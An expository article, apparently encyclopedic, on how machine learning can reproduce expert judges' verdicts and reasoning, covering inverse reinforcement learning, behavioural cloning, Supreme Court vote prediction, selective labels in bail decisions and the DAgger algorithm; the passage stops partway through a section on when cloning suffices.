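# Learning from expert judges: why an expert's reasoning is harder to reproduce than the expert's verdicts

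## What can be learned from watching an expert decide

Learning from expert judges is the study of how a computer system can reproduce the skill of people who decide cases. The expert may be an appeals judge who affirms or reverses a lower court's ruling, a physician who makes a diagnosis, or an examiner who passes or fails a candidate. Psychologists, lawyers, economists and roboticists have all worked on the problem, mostly under different names. Some wanted only to predict the expert's next answer, while others also wanted to know what produced it.

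That difference is an old concern. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgement*, the psychologist Paul Hoffman separated a clinician's judgment from the process that leads to it, which he described as complex and peculiar to each clinician. He thought researchers could still investigate and describe the process rigorously. How far they can do so depends first on the kind of record the expert leaves.

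### Four kinds of record

The simplest record of an expert's judgment is a verdict label, which is the expert's decision in one case, such as "affirm" or "reverse". Verdict labels are plentiful because courts, hospitals and examination boards routinely keep them. However, they leave out everything that led to the decision.

Researchers use "outcome label" in two senses. Strictly, it records what happened after a decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses it this way for bail hearings, where the label is whether a released defendant returns to court without committing another crime. If the judge denies bail, nobody observes the label, just as nobody observes the job performance of a candidate who wasn't hired. Legal researchers often use "outcome" for the verdict itself, as Medvedeva and McBride do in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023). In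 *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), the outcomes of a lawsuit include settlement, which is not a judge's verdict. The distinction matters because a system that learns from verdict labels learns to agree with the judge, mistakes included, whereas a system that learns from what happened afterwards may disagree with her for good reason.

A model may also disagree with an expert for a bad reason. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a child maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The workers consider whether the child is at risk. The models in use predicted a narrower outcome, whether the authorities would later remove the child from the home, and so could miss children whom a milder intervention would help. The researchers found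 high-risk cases that the workers had recognised but that outcome did not fully capture. They therefore trained models on the workers' decisions where the workers seemed to agree, and on the recorded outcome elsewhere. This approach assumes that agreement among experts is a sign of correctness. As the researchers acknowledge, experts can also agree because they share a bias, and the data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

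A demonstration is a record of the steps an expert took and the situation in which she took each one. A physician's demonstration might show that she saw a fever and a stiff neck, ordered a lumbar puncture, read the result and only then chose a drug. Her final diagnosis alone would be a verdict label. Drivers and robot operators produce many demonstrations, but judges produce few, because a court file holds the filings and the ruling and little record of the weeks in between.

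Judges produce rationales, the reasons an expert states for a decision in writing or speech. A published opinion can run to dozens of pages. But the expert often writes her rationale after making up her mind, and for readers she hopes to persuade, so it may not report her reasons accurately, though it is still evidence about them.

### Four aims

The easiest aim is to predict the expert's verdict on a new case similar to the earlier ones. Anyone can score the system by counting how often its predictions match the expert's decisions.

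Acting as the expert would in new situations is harder. A careful driver rarely skids, so records of her driving contain few examples of how she handles a skid. A system that learns from those records but drives slightly worse than she does will eventually skid and have to respond as she would.

Learning to decide for the same reasons as the expert is even harder. A medical student might notice that a consultant orders scans on Tuesdays, and so predict Tuesday's scans quite well. If the consultant chooses Tuesdays because the scanner is free then, the student's predictions will fail as soon as the hospital buys a second scanner, and he will not know why.

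The most ambitious aim is to separate the expert's values from her beliefs and mistakes. Her values are what she is trying to achieve and how she would trade one good against another. Someone who knew them could tell where she had failed by her own standards, or work out what she would choose among options nobody has yet offered her. Economists estimate preferences for this purpose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods in economics and machine learning, gives the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not directly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the car market would respond to tax rates Denmark had never tried. They concluded that a lower tax on cars combined with a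 higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A system that had only learned to predict purchases under the old tax would have provided no basis for these conclusions.

Each aim is harder than the one before, but achieving one does not guarantee achieving the easier ones. Someone who knew an expert's values perfectly might still predict her verdicts badly if the expert often made mistakes.

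### Policies and rewards

Supervised learning is the standard tool for predicting verdicts. A programmer collects pairs (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its label, and an algorithm adjusts a function until its output for each x is close to y. The programmer then tests the function on pairs the algorithm did not use. In most legal applications, x is the text of the facts and y is the court's decision.

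This treats every case as a separate item. Many experts, though, make decisions that change the situation they face next, as when a drug alters the patient's condition. The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states s, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
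- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a reward function R(s, a), which scores states or actions by how much the agent values them.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and as about 0.73 if it arrives three steps from now. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

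A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the expected total discounted reward from following it, E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Behavioural cloning leaves out the reward function and applies supervised learning to pairs of state and expert action. Rawat and Rust point out that behavioural cloning does not have to assume the expert acts optimally. IRL does need some assumption that connects what the expert wants with what she does, but the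 reward function it infers may carry over to settings where a copied policy would fail. Apprenticeship learning more broadly means learning a task from an expert's demonstrations, though since Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) it has often meant doing so through IRL.

To keep the search manageable, IRL methods often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where the vector φ lists the features and the vector w gives their weights. In driving, the features might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well, which is much of the reason for learning one from demonstrations.

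Demonstrations rarely single out one reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander gives an extreme example: if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Still, a learned reward function can be good enough to recommend routes even if nobody can prove it is the one travellers have in mind. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips on Google Maps, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

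### A judge with two possible motives

Suppose an appeals judge has decided 100 cases that differ only in whether precedent favours affirming the conviction and whether the defendant is sympathetic. (This example simplifies an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran with US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*.) In 60 cases, precedent favoured affirming and the defendant was unsympathetic, and she affirmed every time. In the other 40, precedent favoured reversing and the defendant was sympathetic, and she reversed every time. She may have been following precedent, or she may have been following her sympathies.

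| Precedent favours | Defendant | Cases on record | Verdict if she follows precedent | Verdict if she follows sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| affirming | unsympathetic | 60 | affirm | affirm |
| reversing | sympathetic | 40 | reverse | reverse |
| affirming | sympathetic | 0 | affirm | reverse |
| reversing | unsympathetic | 0 | reverse | affirm |

A conflict case is one for which two candidate explanations of an expert's past verdicts predict different verdicts. The bottom two rows of the table are conflict cases, and her record contains none. Ten thousand more cases from the top two rows would not show which explanation is right, because both would fit them as well as they fit the first hundred.

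This problem is hard to detect from a system's accuracy. Suppose the judge follows precedent, the system has learned the sympathy rule, and the two rules give different verdicts in 5% of next year's cases. The system will predict 95% of her verdicts correctly but be wrong about her reason in every case.

To put the same example in terms of rewards, let φ₁ equal 1 when a verdict agrees with precedent and 0 otherwise, and define φ₂ the same way for sympathy. Each case ends once she rules, so transitions play no part. In every case on her record, the verdict she gave scores w₁ + w₂ and the alternative scores 0. Any pair of weights with a positive sum therefore fits all 100 cases, including a weight of 1 on precedent and −0.5 on sympathy, which describes a judge who leans somewhat against her own sympathies.

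If she sides with precedent in a conflict case, w₁ must be at least as large as w₂, but the exact weights remain unknown. A judge with weights of 1 and 0 and a judge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will decide all four kinds of case identically. Their decisions differ only in a new kind of case, such as one where the precedent is so weak that it counts for half. The judge who cares only about precedent still follows it, by 0.5 to 0, while the judge with mixed motives sides with sympathy, by 0.4 to 0.3. Conflict cases can therefore reveal which rule an expert follows without revealing the values that make her follow it.

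Political scientists have looked for conflict cases in the records of real judges. Spaeth and Segal (1999), in *Majority Rule or Minority Will*, counted precedent as an influence on a US Supreme Court justice only if it led to a result that the justice would not otherwise have reached. Justices who dissented from a ruling can be used to test this, because their stated view conflicts with precedent when the same issue returns. These justices rarely switched to following the precedent. Feldman, in *Empirical SCOTUS* (2020), reports that in a 1996 article by the same two researchers, none of the 15 justices sided with precedent more than a third of the time. One exception is Chief Justice John Roberts's vote in *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020) to follow an abortion ruling that he had dissented from and still thought wrong. But that vote is weak evidence of how Roberts treats precedent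 in general, because by Feldman's count he had voted to overturn precedent in over 77% of the decisions since 2005 in which the Court did overturn it.

The test also misses any case in which a judge sincerely treats precedent as her reason but would have decided the same way without it. Under Spaeth and Segal's definition, precedent has no influence in such a case. Conflict cases show which of two considerations prevails, but they don't fully explain why a judge decides as she does.

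### Are reasons really harder to learn than verdicts?

The example suggests that, in general, an expert's reasons are much harder to learn than her verdicts. One could test this directly by training a system on ordinary records and comparing its accuracy on ordinary cases with its accuracy on conflict cases. If the system did about as well on both, without anyone having designed cases for it or questioned the expert, the claim would be doubtful, at least for that expert. This could happen if everyday records contained plenty of conflict cases. The claim would also be weaker if experts' written rationales proved reliable, since one could then learn the reasons by reading them, or if a few well-chosen questions settled what thousands of verdicts had left open.

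The gap in difficulty between reproducing an expert's reasoning and reproducing the verdicts could also close if verdicts are hard to predict. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, forecasts from court filings were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common result. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right at least 95% of the time, but only about 5% of documents allowed a forecast that confident.

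*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence on whether stated reasons help with prediction. In the study, language models predicted how a Supreme Court justice would answer the central question of a case, given a profile of the justice's legal philosophy but not the justice's name. The profile, which a model compiles from the justice's earlier opinions, is in effect a summary of rationales. It covers fourteen dimensions, such as natural law versus legal positivism. Each of the 110 test cases has one opinion of the Court and one dissent, with opposite answers, so a model with no information about the justice scores exactly 50%. With the profiles, ten models averaged 62%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%.

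So stated reasons do carry some information about later verdicts. The profiles improved predictions only for dissents. Without a profile, the models nearly always sided with the Court and gave the dissenter's answer only 9% of the time. With one, they gave it 41% of the time, but made somewhat more errors about justices in the majority. Zheng and colleagues attribute the correct predictions to reasoning about legal philosophy, because the models could not see whose profile it was. But a profile may also predict votes because it reveals the justice's politics. Distinguishing these explanations would require cases in which a justice's legal philosophy and politics favor different verdicts.

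## Predicting verdicts from past verdicts

A classifier is a function that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of verdicts. Supervised learning can fit a classifier to past verdicts without the judge's reasons. It only needs some feature of the cases that correlates with the verdicts, and that feature may be one of the judge's reasons, a side effect of one, or a coincidence.

Take the appeals judge who may be following either precedent or sympathy. Let x₁ be +1 if precedent favours affirming and −1 if it favours reversing, and let x₂ be +1 if the defendant is unsympathetic and −1 if he is sympathetic. Logistic regression, a common classifier, gives the probability that she affirms as

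P(affirm) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)).

Suppose the programmer fits the weights to 40 of the judge's 100 cases and tests them on the other 60. In every case x₁ equals x₂, so the fit depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 3 on precedent and 0 on sympathy give about a 95% probability to each verdict she reached, and so do weights of 0 and 3. Both sets of weights match all 40 training verdicts and all 60 test verdicts.

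Programmers usually add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which in this case makes the two weights equal, for example 1.5 each. The two terms then cancel in a conflict case, and the classifier gives each verdict a probability of 50%. The classifier has a perfect test score but does no better than chance on conflict cases, which are the only cases that could reveal her motive.

Real court records also contain shortcuts for predicting rulings. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) discusses classifiers that predicted rulings of France's Cour de cassation with 97 to 98.6% accuracy from the text of the rulings. That court typically introduces the appellant's argument with one set phrase when it rejects an appeal and another when it overturns the lower court, so a classifier may only be detecting the phrase. In another experiment Zambrano describes, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling gave a model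 only the surnames of the judges at the European Court of Human Rights, and it predicted rulings with 65% accuracy.

### Predicting a vote from the other eight

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, predicted one justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the court's earlier voting record. Their algorithm predicted 83% of votes correctly without any information about the facts, the law or the lower court's ruling.

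The algorithm sorts the justices into blocks and the cases into blocks. It assumes that the chance of a vote for the petitioner, the party who brought the appeal, depends only on the justice's block and the case's block. If justices in one block have cast 17 of 18 votes for the petitioner in one block of cases, the estimated chance that the next such vote also favors the petitioner is (17 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 90%. The eight known votes in the new case indicate which earlier cases it resembles. Since many groupings are possible, the algorithm averages over them and gives more weight to those that fit the record better.

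For comparison, the researchers used a majority rule, which predicts that the missing justice sided with most of the other eight.

| Decisions | Majority rule | Block model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 83% |
| At least two justices dissenting | 53% | 73% |
| Decided 5–4 | 28% | 77% |

The majority rule does badly in 5–4 decisions. If the hidden vote belongs to one of the five, the other eight votes are tied and the prediction is a guess, and if it belongs to one of the four, the prediction is always wrong. On average, the rule predicts 2.5 of the 9 votes correctly.

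To find out where the block model's advantage came from, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo shuffled the votes within each case, which kept each tally but broke up the justices' regular alliances. The block model's accuracy fell to 71%, the same as the majority rule's. So the extra 12 points come from stable voting alliances, which the researchers think probably reflect settled attitudes toward the law. However, a shared legal philosophy and a shared political outlook could produce identical votes. The researchers also note that they cannot separate the justices' habits from the mix of cases, so a court may look unpredictable because its cases are unusually varied.

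How predictable a justice is also depends on the information the predictor has. Legal experts in an earlier study found Justice John Paul Stevens the easiest to predict, but he was relatively hard for the block model to predict because for most of his career he did not vote consistently with the same colleagues.

The 83% relies on knowing the other eight votes, which nobody outside the court knows before the decision, so it is not a forecast. In the earlier study, which covered the court's 2002 term, the experts predicted 67.9% of votes correctly and an algorithm using facts about the cases predicted 66.7%, but both had the harder task of predicting each vote without knowing the others. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also restricted their data to the first 150 suitable cases of each court from 1953 onward, and left out cases with separate concurring opinions or absent justices.

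### Forecasts before the decision

Models restricted to information available before the ruling have done less well. In 2017 Katz, Bommarito and Blackman published a model that used facts such as the legal issue and the lower court's decision. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2019) reports that it correctly predicted 72% of justices' votes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the Supreme Court mostly takes cases it is inclined to reverse, and always predicting reversal is right more than 60% of the time. People can do better by pooling their guesses. Zambrano lists 80.8% accuracy for crowd forecasts that the same three researchers collected.

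Dickinson studied the justices' questions during oral argument in nearly 1,400 cases from 1998 to 2015. He built a separate model for each justice, using the number, length, timing and tone of the questions to each side, and counts of every phrase of up to five words. The models predicted 73% of votes correctly, while always predicting reversal would have been right for 61%. Accuracy ranged from 52% for Justice Sonia Sotomayor to 87% for Chief Justice William Rehnquist. For Sotomayor and Chief Justice John Roberts, the models did worse than always predicting reversal.

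Dickinson partly attributes this range to how much data there was on each justice. But Rehnquist and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, the two most predictable, each took part in fewer than 600 of the cases, while Roberts took part in 831. Some justices may reveal more through their questions. The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting, because the models that predicted earlier votes had usually been trained on later ones.

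The justice who asks a side its first question votes for that side only about 40% of the time. The question probably reflects doubts the justice already has. It helps predict the vote, but it doesn't explain where the doubts came from.

### One model per judge

Most classifiers treat judges as interchangeable. Recent work tests that assumption by modelling individual judges. Some studies, such as the one by Zheng and colleagues, give a language model a written profile of the judge. Zambrano studied French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate, where the law leaves judges wide discretion. French law forbids profiling named judges, so he replaced their names with pseudonyms.

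A language model extracted 31 facts from each of 18,937 rulings, including what each parent had requested, any history of abuse and whether the parents lived near the school. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. He scored them by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. A verdict's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it predicts that verdict with how often it predicts that verdict when the judge gave it. A model that always predicted that the child would live with the mother would be right 67% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 27%.

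The best single-judge model scored 92.85% and the best general model 82.63%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from 63 rulings by one judge and the second from rulings by other judges. A fairer comparison tests both kinds of model on the same judge's cases. In that comparison, with random forests, which combine many decision trees, the single-judge models scored higher for all 13 judges, averaging 84.6% against 79.2%. With each of two other algorithms, they scored higher for 9 of the 13.

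Part of this advantage may come from siblings. The data contain one ruling per child, and siblings usually have similar facts and verdicts. The test sets hold almost exactly a fifth of each judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano split the data by ruling and not by family. If so, a judge's own model may have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, whereas the general model had no such help.

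The models relied mainly on what the parents and children wanted. French judges may rule only on what the parties request, so the requests narrow the possible verdicts before the judge weighs anything. When Zambrano removed the family's wishes from the data, scores fell by as much as 30 points. Removing the facts about abuse, neglect and fitness as a parent left the general model's score almost unchanged, but the judges may still consider abuse. Abuse by the father appears in only about 7% of rulings, so it cannot affect the average score much. A parent with a record of abuse may also ask for less, in which case the requests already reflect some of that information.

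Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, instead added the judge's identity to a single model. They used 13,937 UK employment tribunal decisions to predict whether the claimant won, lost, partly won or had some other result. The language model Gemma-4 reached a macro-F1 of 57.2% after training on the facts and claims alone, and 60.1% when the prompt also identified the judge. The best system reached 65.2%. It represents each judge by a learned list of numbers, and a "gate" controls how much that list affects each prediction. They also trained this system on eleven finer categories of outcome, so knowing the judge accounts for only part of the improvement.

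How a model uses the judge's identity also affects its score. In a smaller model, attaching the judge's numbers to the case description lowered the score from 49.6% to 43.4%, while using the gate instead raised it to 52.7%.

The researchers then kept the text of each case fixed and substituted 32 other judges. The best system's predictions moved more than twice as far as those of a Gemma-4 model with the judge's identity in its prompt. This confirms that the system uses the judge's identity, but nobody knows how the 32 judges would have ruled. The case text also comes from finished judgments, in which a judge may describe the facts in a way that supports her decision. Sójka and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their representations of judges capture patterns in decisions without explaining the reasoning behind them.

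### How much a record leaves open

Even a perfectly consistent judge leaves most of her rule unstated. Suppose ten yes/no factors could matter to her, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. If she decides 200 cases, her record fixes her verdict for at most 200 kinds. At least 824 remain undetermined, and more if some of the 200 cases were alike. Each of these could go either way, so at least 2⁸²⁴ complete rules (a 249-digit number) fit her record perfectly.

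Real cases have more factors. Zambrano's 31 facts allow over two billion combinations, and his 13 judges had between 308 and 824 rulings each.

A classifier can predict verdicts for kinds of case missing from the past verdicts only because its designer added assumptions. The most common assumption is that each factor has a fixed weight and always pushes in the same direction. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for ten yes-or-no factors have this form, so 200 verdicts can narrow the choice a great deal. But the assumption may be false. A judge might hold a defendant's education against him in a fraud case and count it in his favour in a drug case, and a single weight on education can't represent both.

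Predictions can still be good if next year's cases resemble last year's, because many of the kinds of case that past verdicts leave undetermined will rarely come up. The gaps matter when the mix of cases changes, or when someone wants to know what the judge would do in a case unlike any she has decided.

### When the model beats the expert

Psychologists were predicting experts' judgments by giving each piece of information a fixed weight decades before machine learning became common. They called these models "paramorphic", after *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. In mineralogy, a paramorph has the same chemical composition as another mineral but a different crystal structure. Similarly, a paramorphic model may give the same judgments as a clinician through a different process.

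In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg tested how accurate such models are. He reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality test. Every patient already had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to the clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared the clinician's ratings and the model's predictions with the diagnoses.

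| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

The model was more accurate than the clinician it came from in 86% of comparisons. Goldberg had fitted and tested these models on the same patients, which may explain part of their advantage. But when he fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

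Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days, while the model always applies the same weights. His formula for the model's advantage is

advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the model's predictions of them, 0.77 on average. Rₑ, 0.46, measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G, 0.68, is the correlation between the model's predictions and those of the best weighted sum. C, 0.08, is the correlation between the model's errors in predicting the ratings and the best weighted sum's errors in predicting the diagnoses. The first term, about 0.07, is the gain from consistency. The second, about 0.05, is the loss from discarding skill that fixed weights cannot capture. The difference is close to the 0.03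 gap between the typical clinician and the typical model.

The model is more accurate than the clinician because it doesn't copy her exactly. It leaves out the errors she makes on off days, along with some of her sound judgments. Modelling the average judgment of all 29 clinicians brought no improvement, because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency. The model also keeps any mistakes the clinician makes consistently, such as always giving one test score too much weight.

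A weighted sum can fit a clinician's verdicts well even if the clinician doesn't think in weighted sums. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The correct rule depended on combinations of these features and was deliberately not a weighted sum. After training, one person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct ones, but a weighted sum fitted to his answers reached 0.89. In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan found that even random weights outperformed clinicians, as long as each had the right sign. If very different weights predict about equally well, the fitted ones are weak evidence of how much each factor matters to the expert.

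### When the verdict hides the outcome

Goldberg could tell which clinicians were right because every patient had a diagnosis. Courts rarely have anything comparable, since nobody can look up whether an appeal should have succeeded. Bail is a partial exception because the court later learns whether defendants returned for trial, but only for defendants the judge released.

The decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone observes, which Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates how likely a defendant is to fail to appear given that a judge chose to release someone like him, rather than how likely a given defendant is to fail to appear.

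Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released (15%) fail to appear. If the court had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 10.5% (if all 300 detained defendants had appeared) to 40.5% (if none had). More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that judges probably act on information missing from the data. A programmer might therefore be wrong to assume that detained defendants are like released ones with the same criminal record. For example, a judge may have released one of two men with identical records because his employer came to court to vouch for him, and detained the other. A model that has only the records will then underestimate the risk posed by the detained man.

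*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* recounts how Lakkaraju and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. This works if courts assign cases more or less at random, so that every judge gets a similar mix. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one releases 70%. Researchers can start with the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and let an algorithm pick the riskiest to detain until only 70% of her defendants remain free. They then compare the failures among that 70% with those among the defendants the strict judge released. This tests the algorithm against the strict judge without guessing any missing outcomes, but it provides no information about the 10% whom even the lenient judge detained.

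Programmers who want a prediction for every defendant still have to fill in the missing labels for those denied bail. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging, 2026) compared five ways of doing this with records from Pennsylvania. Each method relies on assumptions that nobody can verify, and the choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did.

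The gap can also persist when a model takes over the decisions. If its operators retrain it only on the people it accepted, the new data never include its mistaken rejections. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which people also change their behaviour in response to the model. In that example, training only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that would remain best on data from everyone, accepted or rejected, after they have responded to it.

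Even complete outcome labels would not determine the right verdict. One approach in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) is to quantify the harm of both bad outcomes and detention itself. Suppose two judges agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of failing to appear. One thinks a failure to appear is four times as bad as detention, so she puts the expected harm of release at 0.8 times the harm of detention and releases him. The other thinks it is six times as bad, which raises the figure to 1.2, so she detains him.

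## Copying an expert's conduct step by step

A judge who runs a hearing makes many decisions before she rules. She frames the issues, admits or excludes evidence, and adjourns if a party needs more time. A system that runs the hearing in her place has to choose every step, and each choice affects the situations it faces next.

The simplest way to build such a system is behavioural cloning. The programmer starts with n recorded hearings. Each is a list of pairs (s, a), where s describes the situation at one step, including the papers filed and the orders made so far, and a is what the judge did. The programmer then chooses a set of candidate policies, such as all possible settings of a neural network, and searches for the one with the lowest log loss,

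Σ log(1 / π(a | s)),

summed over every step of every hearing. If a policy gives the judge's actual choice a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives her choice a probability of 0.01, the step adds 4.6. The resulting policy also covers situations the judge never faced.

When a learner copies a judge's conduct step by step, nobody has to write down what makes a hearing go well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the similar example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

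### How small errors grow

Supervised learning normally assumes that the system will be used on the same mix of examples it learned from. Behavioural cloning violates this assumption because the situations in the training data resulted from the judge's choices, but once the system is in use, its own choices produce the situations it faces.

Suppose the system treats a dispute about a misleading sales brochure as a simple claim for late delivery. It may then exclude the brochure as irrelevant and later hear witnesses whose evidence seems pointless without it. The judge's records would be little help here, because the judge probably rarely made such a mistake and so left few examples of how to recover from one.

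Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how serious this can be. Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's error rate in the situations the expert reaches, averaged over the steps. Each bad step counts as one error. If an error affects only the step where it happens, a learner with a 1% error rate is expected to make Tε = 0.5 errors over 50 steps.

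If errors spread, the learner may do badly at every step after its first error, for a total loss of at most T = 50. Until that first error, it is in the same situations the expert would have reached, so the chance that it ever goes wrong is at most the sum of its error rates over the 50 steps, Tε = 0.5. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε = 25.

Some tasks reach this limit. In a 50-step hearing, a learner can average a 1% error rate in the expert's situations by getting the first step wrong half the time and making no other errors there. If a wrong first step makes the whole hearing wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of error at every step, and the first error makes every later step wrong, the expected number is about 11. That is less than half the worst case but more than 20 times the 0.5 expected when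 errors don't spread.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a system to copy a human player's steering in a racing game whose track floats in space. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the system often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, which left no examples of how to get free.

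### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

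After enough rounds, the programmer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the brochure case, the judge would see the hearing after the system had misframed it. She might say she would invite both sides to restate the issues, and the next policy could learn from that correction.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 2, 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, uTε is 1, compared with 25 for cloning. But some errors can't be repaired, such as letting a jury hear an inadmissible confession. Then u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. The error rate also now covers the situations that the learner's successive policies reached, where 1% may be harder to achieve.

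In the racing game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each. Since the system steered five times a second, those images amount to about 50 minutes of driving. If programmers simulated 100 hearings of 50 steps each and a judge spent five minutes on each step, she would work for more than 400 hours. The hearings would have to be simulated because no court would let a half-trained system try real cases.

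Having an expert label the situations a learner reaches would be hard to justify if the same number of ordinary demonstrations worked equally well. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested this on a robot task. With 111,555 labelled steps each, DAgger, which uses such labels, scored 90.7%, and cloning, which uses only demonstrations, scored 78.8%. Training on situations the learner had reached still gave 87.8% with only 26,373 labels, so in this task the choice of situations mattered more than the number of labels.

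Programmers can also ask the expert fewer questions. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) ask about one randomly chosen situation from each run. By their analysis, this is a better use of the expert's time than recording more demonstrations if an answer takes much less than R/μ times the effort of recording a step, where R is the largest possible total reward and μ is the most reward a single error can lose. If R is 50 and μ is 2, an answer has to take well under 25 times the effort. On several of four simulated robot tasks, their method did as well as cloning or better while using half as many labels.

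DAgger also relies on the expert giving good answers in situations she would never have got into herself. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) provides some evidence on this from language model training in which a stronger model scores every step a weaker one takes. A common explanation for failures in this training is that the weaker model's errors compound, leading it into situations where the stronger one is unreliable. The researchers let the stronger model take over late in the task, where the two disagreed most, and it did better from there than the weaker model had. They conclude that compounding error is only part of the explanation.

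### When cloning is enough

For over a decade, the T²ε result was a standard argument for asking the expert. Then Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can avoid the penalty for long tasks. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but it takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how many recorded demonstrations a learner needs.

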